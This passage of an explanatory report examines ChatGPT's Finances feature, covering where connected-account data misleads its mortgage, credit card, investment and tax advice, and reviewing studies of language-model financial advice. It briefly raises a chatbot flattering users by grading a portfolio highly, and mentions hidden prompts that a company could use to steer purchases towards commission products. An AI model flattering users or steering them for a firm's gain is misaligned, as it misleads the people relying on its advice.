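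The last row shows an error that connected accounts could introduce. The rule uses income before tax, but her bank records show only what her employer deposits. If ChatGPT applies the percentages to those deposits, it will underestimate the loan by almost $120,000. This wouldn't happen if she typed her salary in her question. With connected accounts, ChatGPT should ask for a pay stub or her salary before tax.

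The tax and insurance row matters for a plan like OpenAI's because Illinois property taxes are among the highest in the country. Using a national average could make an answer as inaccurate as missing a large debt would.

### A debt ChatGPT can't see

The table also shows that missing debts don't always matter. A user with $300 of monthly debt payments could have another $433 before the 36% limit starts to reduce the loan, so a missing payment of $400 changes nothing. Beyond $433, every further $100 of monthly payments lowers the loan by almost $16,000, so a missing payment of $700 lowers it by $42,000.

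ChatGPT could miss a $700 payment if she makes it from an account at a bank she hasn't connected, or if it is for a student loan whose payments haven't started. It would then tell her she can borrow $327,000. With the $700 included, her housing and debts would come to $3,567 a month, which is 39% of her income before tax and more than half of her take-home pay.

A mortgage lender would probably find a debt that ChatGPT missed if it is on the buyer's credit report. That protects her from some of the harm, but by then she may have spent months looking at homes she can't afford. The harm is greater if the lender can't see the debt either, as with a loan from her parents. So before estimating what she can afford, ChatGPT should list the debts it has counted and ask her if any are missing.

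### From the loan to the price

The price she can pay also depends on her cash. Suppose her accounts hold $60,000. If ChatGPT treats all of it as a down payment, it will suggest a price of about $387,000. But she might need $10,000 for closing costs (the fees and prepaid bills due when she completes the purchase) and want to keep $15,000 in case she needs repairs or loses her job. That leaves $35,000 for the down payment, which lowers the price she can pay to about $362,000.

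A $35,000 down payment is less than 10% of that price. Lenders usually require mortgage insurance when a buyer puts down less than 20%, and a premium of $150 a month would reduce the loan the rule allows by about another $24,000. ChatGPT has access to the $60,000 balance, but the balance doesn't show that some of the money is meant for something else. She could save the amount she wants to keep in reserve as a financial memory.

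Account data could still make the answer better than an ordinary mortgage calculator's. At the rule's limit, the user would spend $2,867 a month on housing and debts, leaving about $3,630 of her $6,500 take-home pay. If her records show that she spends $4,000 a month on everything else, she would fall short by almost $370 a month. A calculator that uses only her income and debts would miss this. ChatGPT could catch the shortfall from her account data if it has counted her spending correctly, but nobody has published a test of whether it does.

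### Paying off card balances

People with several card balances usually save the most interest by making the minimum payment on every card and putting any extra money towards the one with the highest APR. Paying an extra $500 on a card at 27% saves about $135 in interest over a year, compared with about $90 on a card at 18%.

The $45 difference is small, but it grows if she repeats the mistake. If she sends an extra $500 to the 18% card every month while she still has a large balance on the 27% card, she will pay about $290 more in interest over the first year than if she had sent the extra money to the 27% card.

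OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for a practical plan to pay down credit card debt. If a bank hasn't shared a card's APR, ChatGPT should ask the user for it instead of guessing, because they can find it on their statement in a minute.

ChatGPT could sometimes estimate a card's interest rate from her transactions. If she carried about $3,000 on a card all month and the bank charged her $67.50 in interest, the rate is about 27%. This works less well if the balance changed a lot during the month, or if part of it has a promotional rate. If a card charges 0% until March and 27% afterwards, the balance appears to cost her nothing in December, but she may need to pay it off before the offer ends. Ideally, ChatGPT would state the rate it used for each card and ask her to check any it had estimated.

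### What the Experian connection adds

A credit report can fill some of the gaps in bank data. Users who connect theirs can ask ChatGPT about the accounts, balances, credit limits, payment history and recent applications that lenders have reported to Experian. If the home buyer in the example has a car loan at a bank she didn't connect, the loan may appear in the report. The help page doesn't list APRs among the available details, so the report probably won't show which card costs the most.

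The report also helps with questions about credit utilization, the share of a user's credit limits that she is using. High utilization tends to lower a credit score, and one of OpenAI's suggested prompts asks which card contributes most to the user's utilization. Suppose she owes $1,800 on a card with a $2,000 limit at 18%, and $3,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit at 27%. Putting $500 towards the 27% card saves more interest, but putting it towards the 18% card cuts that card's balance from 90% of its limit to 65%, which might raise her score more.

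Which one is better depends on her plans. If she is about to apply for the $327,000 mortgage, and a higher score lowers the rate by an eighth of a percentage point, she would save about $320 a year, far more than the $45 in card interest she gives up. Her score might not rise enough to get her a lower rate, though, and if she isn't borrowing soon, she should save the $45 in interest. ChatGPT needs information about the mortgage to give the right advice on the cards.

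The Experian score and report update once a month, and each balance is the one the lender last reported. If a user pays off a $2,000 balance the day after the report date, ChatGPT might get a balance of zero from Plaid and $2,000 from Experian. It should plan the user's payments with the newer figure and explain why their score hasn't changed.

A lender may see a different credit score from the one in ChatGPT. Finances shows VantageScore 3.0, which runs from 300 to 850. Some lenders use other scoring models or reports from the other two large credit bureaus, TransUnion and Equifax, and some debts appear at only one or two of the three. OpenAI warns that if a lender's score is lower, the user may face a higher rate or a rejection. A user who expects the best mortgage rate because of the score in ChatGPT could therefore be too optimistic.

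Even Experian doesn't use VantageScore 3.0 for everything it offers ChatGPT users. It launched a separate credit card app in ChatGPT on 27 August, and the card matches on Experian's website use FICO Score 8 (Experian, 2026).

### Choosing a card

To help a user choose a new credit card, ChatGPT should first find out whether she pays her bill in full. If she does, the APR hardly matters and she can compare rewards and fees, but if she carries a balance, the interest can easily outweigh the rewards.

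The user in OpenAI's savings example spent an average of $1,170 a month on groceries and dining. Suppose one card pays 4% back on both and charges $95 a year, and another pays 2% with no fee. The first would leave the user about $186 a year better off. But if they carry a $3,000 balance all year, and the first card charges 27% interest and the second 18%, the first costs $270 more in interest, which makes the second card better by $84.

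Connected accounts could really help with choosing a credit card, because ChatGPT can use actual spending instead of the user's guess. But it still has to match its spending categories to the card issuer's. Many cards don't count groceries from superstores or warehouse clubs towards a grocery bonus, so someone who buys groceries at Target may earn less than ChatGPT predicts.

ChatGPT also needs current card terms. PYMNTS's *AI Opens a New Distribution Channel for Credit* argues that personalized results should reflect lenders' actual eligibility criteria rather than an AI model's inference. Even if a model can work out which card would pay the user most, it can't tell from her bank records whether the issuer will accept her. This matters because applying may lower her credit score, so it would be sensible for ChatGPT to first ask whether she plans to apply for a mortgage.

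Experian's card app shows terms such as annual fees, rewards rates and APR ranges inside the conversation, but it doesn't make personal recommendations. Experian told CardRates that the offers inside ChatGPT don't use the consumer's credit profile (Lazarony, 2026, *New Experian ChatGPT App Helps Shoppers Compare Credit Cards*). To see matched offers, users have to log in on Experian's website. So a user might let ChatGPT read her Experian report in Finances and then get card suggestions from Experian's own app that don't consider it.

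The app also lists only cards from Experian's partners. Users can ask ChatGPT to compare these with other cards, such as those from their own credit union, and then check the terms on the issuer's website.

### Have the Intuit features launched?

OpenAI planned, with Intuit's help, to show users their approval odds for a recommended card and let them apply for it inside ChatGPT. As of early December 2026, neither feature appears to have launched in Finances. The help page lists only Plaid and Experian as connections and says Finances can't open financial accounts. OpenAI's release notes from mid-August to the end of October have no entry for either feature.

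Part of the promise is available elsewhere in ChatGPT, through Intuit's separate app for Credit Karma, its credit monitoring and comparison service. Free, Plus and Pro users in the United States can use the app. Intuit says it lets people shop for cards and loans that "they're more likely to be approved for", based on their financial profile. That is close to approval odds, but Intuit doesn't mention a percentage or an application that users can complete in the chat.

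The Credit Karma app might suggest better cards than Finances, because Intuit has data on credit profiles and offers. The best recommendation would combine that data with the user's spending, which Finances has, but neither company describes a way for the Credit Karma app to read the accounts connected to Finances.

### Is ChatGPT paid for referrals?

It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI earns a fee when a ChatGPT user takes out a card or loan. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's deal with Intuit, announced in November 2025, was expected to bring OpenAI more than $100 million, but did not mention referral fees. *Intuit Strikes $100M Deal to Bring TurboTax and QuickBooks Into ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed a uniform fee structure for apps inside ChatGPT at the time.

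Card issuers can pay card marketplaces roughly $100 to $300 for each new cardholder, according to PaymentsJournal's *Experian Hooked Up With ChatGPT, So We Asked ChatGPT Why*, which also notes that the marketplaces' objectivity is a persistent concern for regulators. A marketplace that earns $300 from one card and nothing from another has a reason to favour the first, even if the second would save the user more. A marketplace's app inside ChatGPT has the same incentive whether or not OpenAI gets a share of the payment.

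OpenAI can also earn money from lenders through advertising. TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers* reports that a policy update of 15 July 2026 lets OpenAI accept US ads for credit cards, mortgages and personal loans case by case. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports that OpenAI had already stopped excluding ads by default from all conversations about financial advice, although a spokesperson said such ads appeared only in limited circumstances.

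OpenAI says it doesn't place ads near sensitive content, and a June version of its ad policies listed serious financial hardship as a sensitive context. If that rule still applies and works as intended, someone who can't pay her card bills shouldn't see an ad for another card beside the answer, though someone comparing travel cards might. There is no public evidence that OpenAI sells recommendations within the answers themselves.

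## How good is the advice on investments?

Nobody appears to have published a test of Finances' investment advice using real accounts. TechRadar's reviewer asked only about spending, and OpenAI's launch post includes no answer about a portfolio. The closest evidence comes from a different app, where customers bought more index funds after they began using an AI assistant that could read their portfolios. An index fund holds all or most of the stocks in a market, and finance professors have long recommended such funds over picking individual stocks.

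### From showing holdings to recommending changes

Finances can show investors how their portfolio is divided among types of assets, how much each stock position changed that day, and how their net worth has changed over time. They can also ask questions such as "How is my portfolio allocated?"

Reporting holdings is the easiest task, and users can check the answer against a brokerage statement. But a correct report can still be uninformative. OpenAI's help page lists equities, bonds, ETFs, cash and crypto as examples of the categories in the portfolio display. An ETF, or exchange-traded fund, trades like a stock but may hold stocks, bonds or almost anything else. A user with $60,000 in a stock ETF and $40,000 in a bond ETF might see a portfolio that is 100% ETFs, which doesn't show how risky it is.

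ChatGPT has to know what the funds invest in to explain the risk. It could then tell this user that a 40% fall in stocks would cost them about $24,000 if the bonds held their value.

Recommending a change is harder still, because the right choice depends on when the user needs the money and how they would react to a loss. OpenAI is cautious about this part of the product, and says on its help page that ChatGPT can provide information to help users think through decisions such as raising retirement contributions.

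In practice, ChatGPT probably recommends changes when users ask for them. *ChatGPT's Portfolio Advice*, a post on the personal finance forum HumbleDollar, describes a separate test by an investor who typed in the details of several accounts. ChatGPT suggested next steps and graded the portfolio "A- to an A". Its advice was very similar to that of the investor's certified financial planner.

That is encouraging, but the portfolio already reflected the planner's advice, so there may have been little to criticise. A chatbot that tends to flatter its users would also have given the portfolio a high grade. A better test would use a portfolio with a serious flaw.

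### When ChatGPT sees only part of the portfolio

Suppose a user has $100,000 in a brokerage account, all in stocks, and $300,000 in a retirement account that is 60% stocks and 40% bonds. She owns $280,000 of stocks, or 70% of her $400,000. If she connects only the brokerage account, ChatGPT will report that she has 100% in stocks.

| | What ChatGPT sees | Her whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $100,000 | $400,000 |
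| Share in stocks | 100% | 70% |
| Loss if stocks fall 40% and bonds hold their value | $40,000 (40%) | $112,000 (28%) |
| Share in stocks if she sells $30,000 of them and buys bonds | 70% | 62.5% |

ChatGPT would overstate her percentage loss and understate her loss in dollars. If 70% is the share she wants, she doesn't need to do anything. But ChatGPT might tell her to sell $30,000 of stocks, which would move her away from that target and could leave her with a tax bill.

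This mistake could easily affect people who have planned well. Investors often keep their bonds in a retirement account, where the interest isn't taxed each year, and their stocks in a taxable one. Each account then looks unbalanced on its own, even if the whole portfolio is sensible.

She can fix most of the problem by adding the retirement account as a financial memory. In her case, an outdated memory would cause a much smaller error than a missing account. If all her stocks rose by 20%, her true share in stocks would be about 74%, but ChatGPT would calculate 71% from the old figures. ChatGPT should ask whether the user has other investments before recommending any change to a portfolio.

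### What else the accounts leave out

Connecting every account still wouldn't show how much risk the user is willing to take. Two people could hold the same $400,000 portfolio, one planning to retire in 30 years and the other to buy a house in two. The second person probably has far too much in stocks, but the holdings alone don't show this.

Workplace retirement plans normally offer a limited menu of funds. The account data may include the funds a user owns, but OpenAI doesn't list the plan's other funds among the data it receives. ChatGPT could therefore recommend an ETF that the user can't buy in the plan. Its answer would be more useful if the user pasted in the menu and each fund's annual fee. On $300,000, a 0.60% fee costs $1,650 a year more than a 0.05% fee.

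Some investment statements don't show how an account will be taxed. Allan Roth, a financial adviser in Colorado, gave four statements to Anthropic's Claude and described the results in Advisor Perspectives (2026). The statement from his workplace plan didn't separate traditional holdings, where withdrawals are taxable, from Roth holdings, where they are usually tax-free, so he had to type in the split himself.

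He also told Claude to aim for 68% in stocks, with two-thirds of that in US companies and the rest abroad. So Claude didn't have to decide how much risk suited him, which is probably the most important part of the advice. It mainly had to add up the holdings and work out how to reach the target. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that he was mostly pleased, but that the one glaring problem was the math.

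This test used Claude, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 makes such errors. But uploading statements is similar to what Finances does automatically, and the arithmetic is the same whichever model does it. A user who asks ChatGPT how to reach a target should add up the proposed holdings before trading.

### A field study with linked portfolios

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when a language model can read people's portfolios. Valerie Baldinger, a researcher at New York University, studied customers of Mezzi, a US wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She could match their conversations to their trades and holdings.

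She compared the change in investors' purchases when they began using the assistant with the change in other investors' purchases over the same period. Using the assistant raised the share of purchases going to index funds by 7.6 percentage points. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), by her PhD supervisor, reports this as a relative increase of about 23%, which implies a rise from roughly 33% to 41%.

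Baldinger also estimated how much expected return investors were giving up because their portfolios were poorly diversified. The assistant reduced this loss by 0.43 percentage points a year on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified investors. On $100,000, that is $430 and $1,010 a year. These are estimates of what the portfolios should earn for their level of risk, so an investor could still have done worse after switching to index funds.

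Many customers appear to have followed the AI assistant's investment advice. In December 2025, Mezzi changed the hidden instructions it gave the models to encourage recommendations of specific investments, and it reversed the change in January. Gupta reports that the share of answers with such a recommendation rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of purchases going to funds rose by 8 percentage points while the new instructions were in place and fell by 8 points afterwards. This rise and fall would be hard to explain if customers had simply been planning to buy index funds before they started using the assistant.

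This also means that a company can influence what its users buy by editing text they never see. Mezzi's change moved money into funds, but another company might favour products that pay it a commission. OpenAI's launch post and help page don't include the instructions for Finances, so we can't use Mezzi's figures to predict how often ChatGPT recommends a purchase there.

Investors were more likely to follow answers that drew heavily on their own portfolios. That is good if the data are complete. But in the example above, a mistaken warning that the user has 100% of her money in stocks would look as personal as a correct one, and might be as persuasive.

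The results probably apply in part to GPT-5.5. Gupta reports the same preference for funds across different models, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one version of ChatGPT. However, Mezzi's customers had chosen a wealth management service and may have been more willing than ordinary ChatGPT users to act on investment advice. Baldinger was an unpaid contractor for Mezzi and reports no financial interest in it.

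### Which investments do language models favour?

Language models seem to recommend very different portfolios depending on how people ask. When investors in Baldinger's data hadn't mentioned a particular stock, about 90% of the buy recommendations were for funds. But Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several models and found that the resulting portfolios were undiversified.

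The models in that study favoured large companies, stocks that had recently risen, and companies with high share prices relative to the accounting value of their assets. They chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received. The portfolios didn't earn significantly more than comparable stocks. A Finances user who asks which stocks to buy may therefore get a list of famous companies. Asking how to invest $10,000 might instead lead to a recommendation for an index fund, which is better for most people.

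Recommendations for funds can be lopsided too. Gupta reports that 54% of the AI recommendations on Mezzi were for one Vanguard ETF, VTI, which held only 16% of the assets in its category. VTI covers nearly the whole US stock market at a very low cost, so this is a much smaller problem than recommending a few popular stocks. But someone who buys only VTI owns no foreign stocks, whereas Roth wanted a third of his stocks to be foreign.

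*Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, by Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, also found signs of a preference for investments in the investor's home country. The researchers asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles. Larger models adapted better to the investor than smaller ones. The advice was generally suitable and took account of important characteristics such as risk tolerance, which fits Bond University's finding that GPT-5.5's choice among three portfolios depended mainly on risk tolerance and time horizon.

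Fieberg and colleagues also found that the recommended portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may have learned from its training data which investments did well. In both studies, the researchers described the investor to the model, whereas a Finances user might connect her accounts and never mention how much risk she can accept.

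### Can a model learn what an investor wants?

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-FinRe*, tested whether models could work out an investor's attitude to risk from earlier conversations. Ten participants answered a questionnaire and then made 23 purchases each in a simulation, choosing from ten large US stocks at real prices from August and September 2025. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each person disliked risk, and calculated how well each stock suited them:

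U = μ − λσ² − γD

Here μ is the stock's average return over the previous seven days, σ² measures how much the return varied, and D is the stock's largest fall from a peak during that week. The numbers λ and γ are larger for people who dislike volatility and losses more. GPT-5.2 and six other models read simulated conversations based on each participant's answers and choices, then ranked the ten stocks.

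| Measure | Random ranking | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Best of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the ranking under the formula (1 is perfect) | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Top stock was the one the participant bought | 10% | 42% | 29% | 54% |
| Agreement with a ranking based only on the person's dislike of risk (1 is perfect) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.2's score of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because a random ranking scores 0.73. The researchers also gave the models recommendations from three simulated advisers, one of which followed the formula they used to score the models. A model could therefore score well by copying that adviser.

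More importantly, the formula rewards stocks that did well in the previous week. A planner would tell most people not to choose investments that way, and the models couldn't recommend an index fund instead. So a high score doesn't show that the advice would be good for a household.

Matching the participant's purchases isn't clearly good either, since people often buy the wrong stocks. The low agreement with the risk-based ranking is more worrying. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the seven models, but its score of 0.28 means it put only about 64% of pairs of stocks in the same order as that ranking, compared with 50% for guessing.

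GPT-5.2 ranked the stocks better when it could read the earlier conversations, with clear gains in the first ten steps, while GPT-4o improved much less. This is the most relevant finding for Finances because it suggests that financial memories could help ChatGPT fit its advice to the user. GPT-5.5 can probably use earlier conversations this way too, but its scores might be quite different, partly because the researchers limited answers to 126 tokens, or roughly 95 words. This limit leaves a reasoning model little room to work through a problem.

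### Trading on the news

Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, gave several models $10,000 each in simulated money and let them trade US stocks and ETFs every hour from 19 November 2025 to 9 January 2026. GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained about 4.3%. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, gained 14.2%.

Seven weeks is too short to tell skill from luck, so these results don't show that DeepSeek is a good investor or that GPT-5 is a bad one. They are also weak evidence about Finances, because it can't trade. But GPT-5 would have done better by buying an index fund in November and holding it, as the models on Mezzi tended to recommend.

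The researchers also built a benchmark from 201,247 decisions by 151 investors, including fund managers and YouTube commentators. Each model had to propose an investment based on an investor's profile and recent news. GPT-5 scored 4.1 out of 5 for the plausibility of its logic, but 1.8 for how well it used the events it was given.

The paper also gives GPT-5 an overall score of 3.1 out of 10, but under the paper's own formula it should be at least 3.55, because the two reasoning scores average 2.95 and GPT-5's 40% win rate should add at least 0.6. The text reports that four of five models beat the experts' profits and earned full marks for results, but the table lists only four models, and their overall scores are too low for any of them to have done so.

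If the two reasoning scores are reliable, the gap between them shows that an argument for buying a stock can sound logical and still rest on the wrong facts. GPT-5.5 may be better at choosing the relevant news than GPT-5, which is several versions older, but this study can't establish that. A user who asks ChatGPT whether to sell after a bad day should check the events it cites as well as its reasoning.

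### What financial advisers think

A week after the launch, The Daily Upside's *ChatGPT Can Now Give Advice By Linking to Clients’ Bank Accounts* quoted two advisers. Chris Maudlin of AlphaCore Wealth Advisory called the tool "great from a very basic budgeting and planning standpoint", but said it would always fail on complex needs. Andrew Herzog, a certified financial planner, was more concerned about accountability and asked whether someone who got bad advice would sue OpenAI. The article doesn't report that either had used Finances.

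In November, Shannon Reid, president of Osaic, a network of more than 10,000 advisers, similarly said that people need an adviser when their lives become more complicated, for example after an inheritance. She often uses ChatGPT but said there was "no way" she would give it her bank account information (Cohen, 2026, *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*), so her view of Finances doesn't come from using it with her own accounts.

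All three work for firms that sell advice, so they have a reason to find limits in a cheap competitor. Their distinction between basic and complex needs is still plausible. Moving from a few stocks to an index fund is a simple change that helps many people, and Baldinger found the largest gains among the least diversified investors. A couple with several retirement accounts, employer shares and an inheritance would give ChatGPT many more chances to miss something. But Maudlin's "always" is a prediction, and no published test compares Finances with a planner on a complex case.

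### Tax on selling an investment

Good advice for a retirement account can be poor advice for a brokerage account, partly because of tax. Selling stocks at a profit usually creates a tax bill in a brokerage account but normally doesn't in a retirement account.

Suppose the user with the $400,000 portfolio is single and earns $110,000 in 2026, with no other income and the standard deduction. ChatGPT suggests selling $30,000 of stocks in her brokerage account, which she bought for $20,000. That purchase price is her cost basis, and the $10,000 difference is her taxable gain. Her federal tax depends on facts that ChatGPT may not have:

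| Situation | Federal tax on the sale |
|---|---|
| She held the stocks for more than a year | $1,500 |
| She held them for a year or less | $2,200 |
| ChatGPT wrongly treats the whole $30,000 as a long-term gain | $4,500 |
| She makes the change inside her retirement account | $0 |

OpenAI's help page doesn't specify whether ChatGPT receives cost basis or purchase dates. If they are missing, ChatGPT should ask for them before it recommends a sale. In the HumbleDollar investor's test, ChatGPT changed its analysis after the investor confirmed that the taxable account had unrealised gains, so it can use this kind of information.

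Unconnected accounts can cause tax mistakes too. If the user sells a fund at a loss and buys the same fund within 30 days before or after the sale, US rules generally stop her from deducting the loss. The rule applies even if she buys the fund in her individual retirement account, perhaps through an automatic monthly investment. If that account isn't connected, ChatGPT might suggest the sale to lower her taxes without knowing about the purchase that prevents the deduction.

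Tax Checkup, the tax planning tool in Finances, could help her estimate the cost of a sale. It covers federal and sometimes state income tax, and compares the estimate with what the user has already paid. It starts with questions about filing status, household and expected income. Users can enter amounts or upload documents such as a pay stub.

The help page doesn't mention investment sales, so it's unclear whether Tax Checkup prompts users for the cost basis or applies the lower rates for long-term gains. The user can check by running the estimate with and without the gain. If it shows a $900 refund without the sale and $600 owed with it, the sale adds $1,500 to her federal tax, which is the right amount for a long-term gain. If the difference is $2,200, Tax Checkup has probably treated the gain as ordinary income.

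At launch, OpenAI said it planned to let users ask about the tax on a stock sale, get an estimate powered by Intuit and book a session with a local tax expert, all inside ChatGPT. The current help page doesn't describe the estimate or the booking.

The user can often avoid the tax. To reduce stocks from 70% to 65% of her portfolio, for example, she could move $20,000 from stocks to bonds inside her retirement account without owing tax. She could also put about $31,000 of new savings into bonds over time. ChatGPT can suggest the first option only if it has information about the retirement account.
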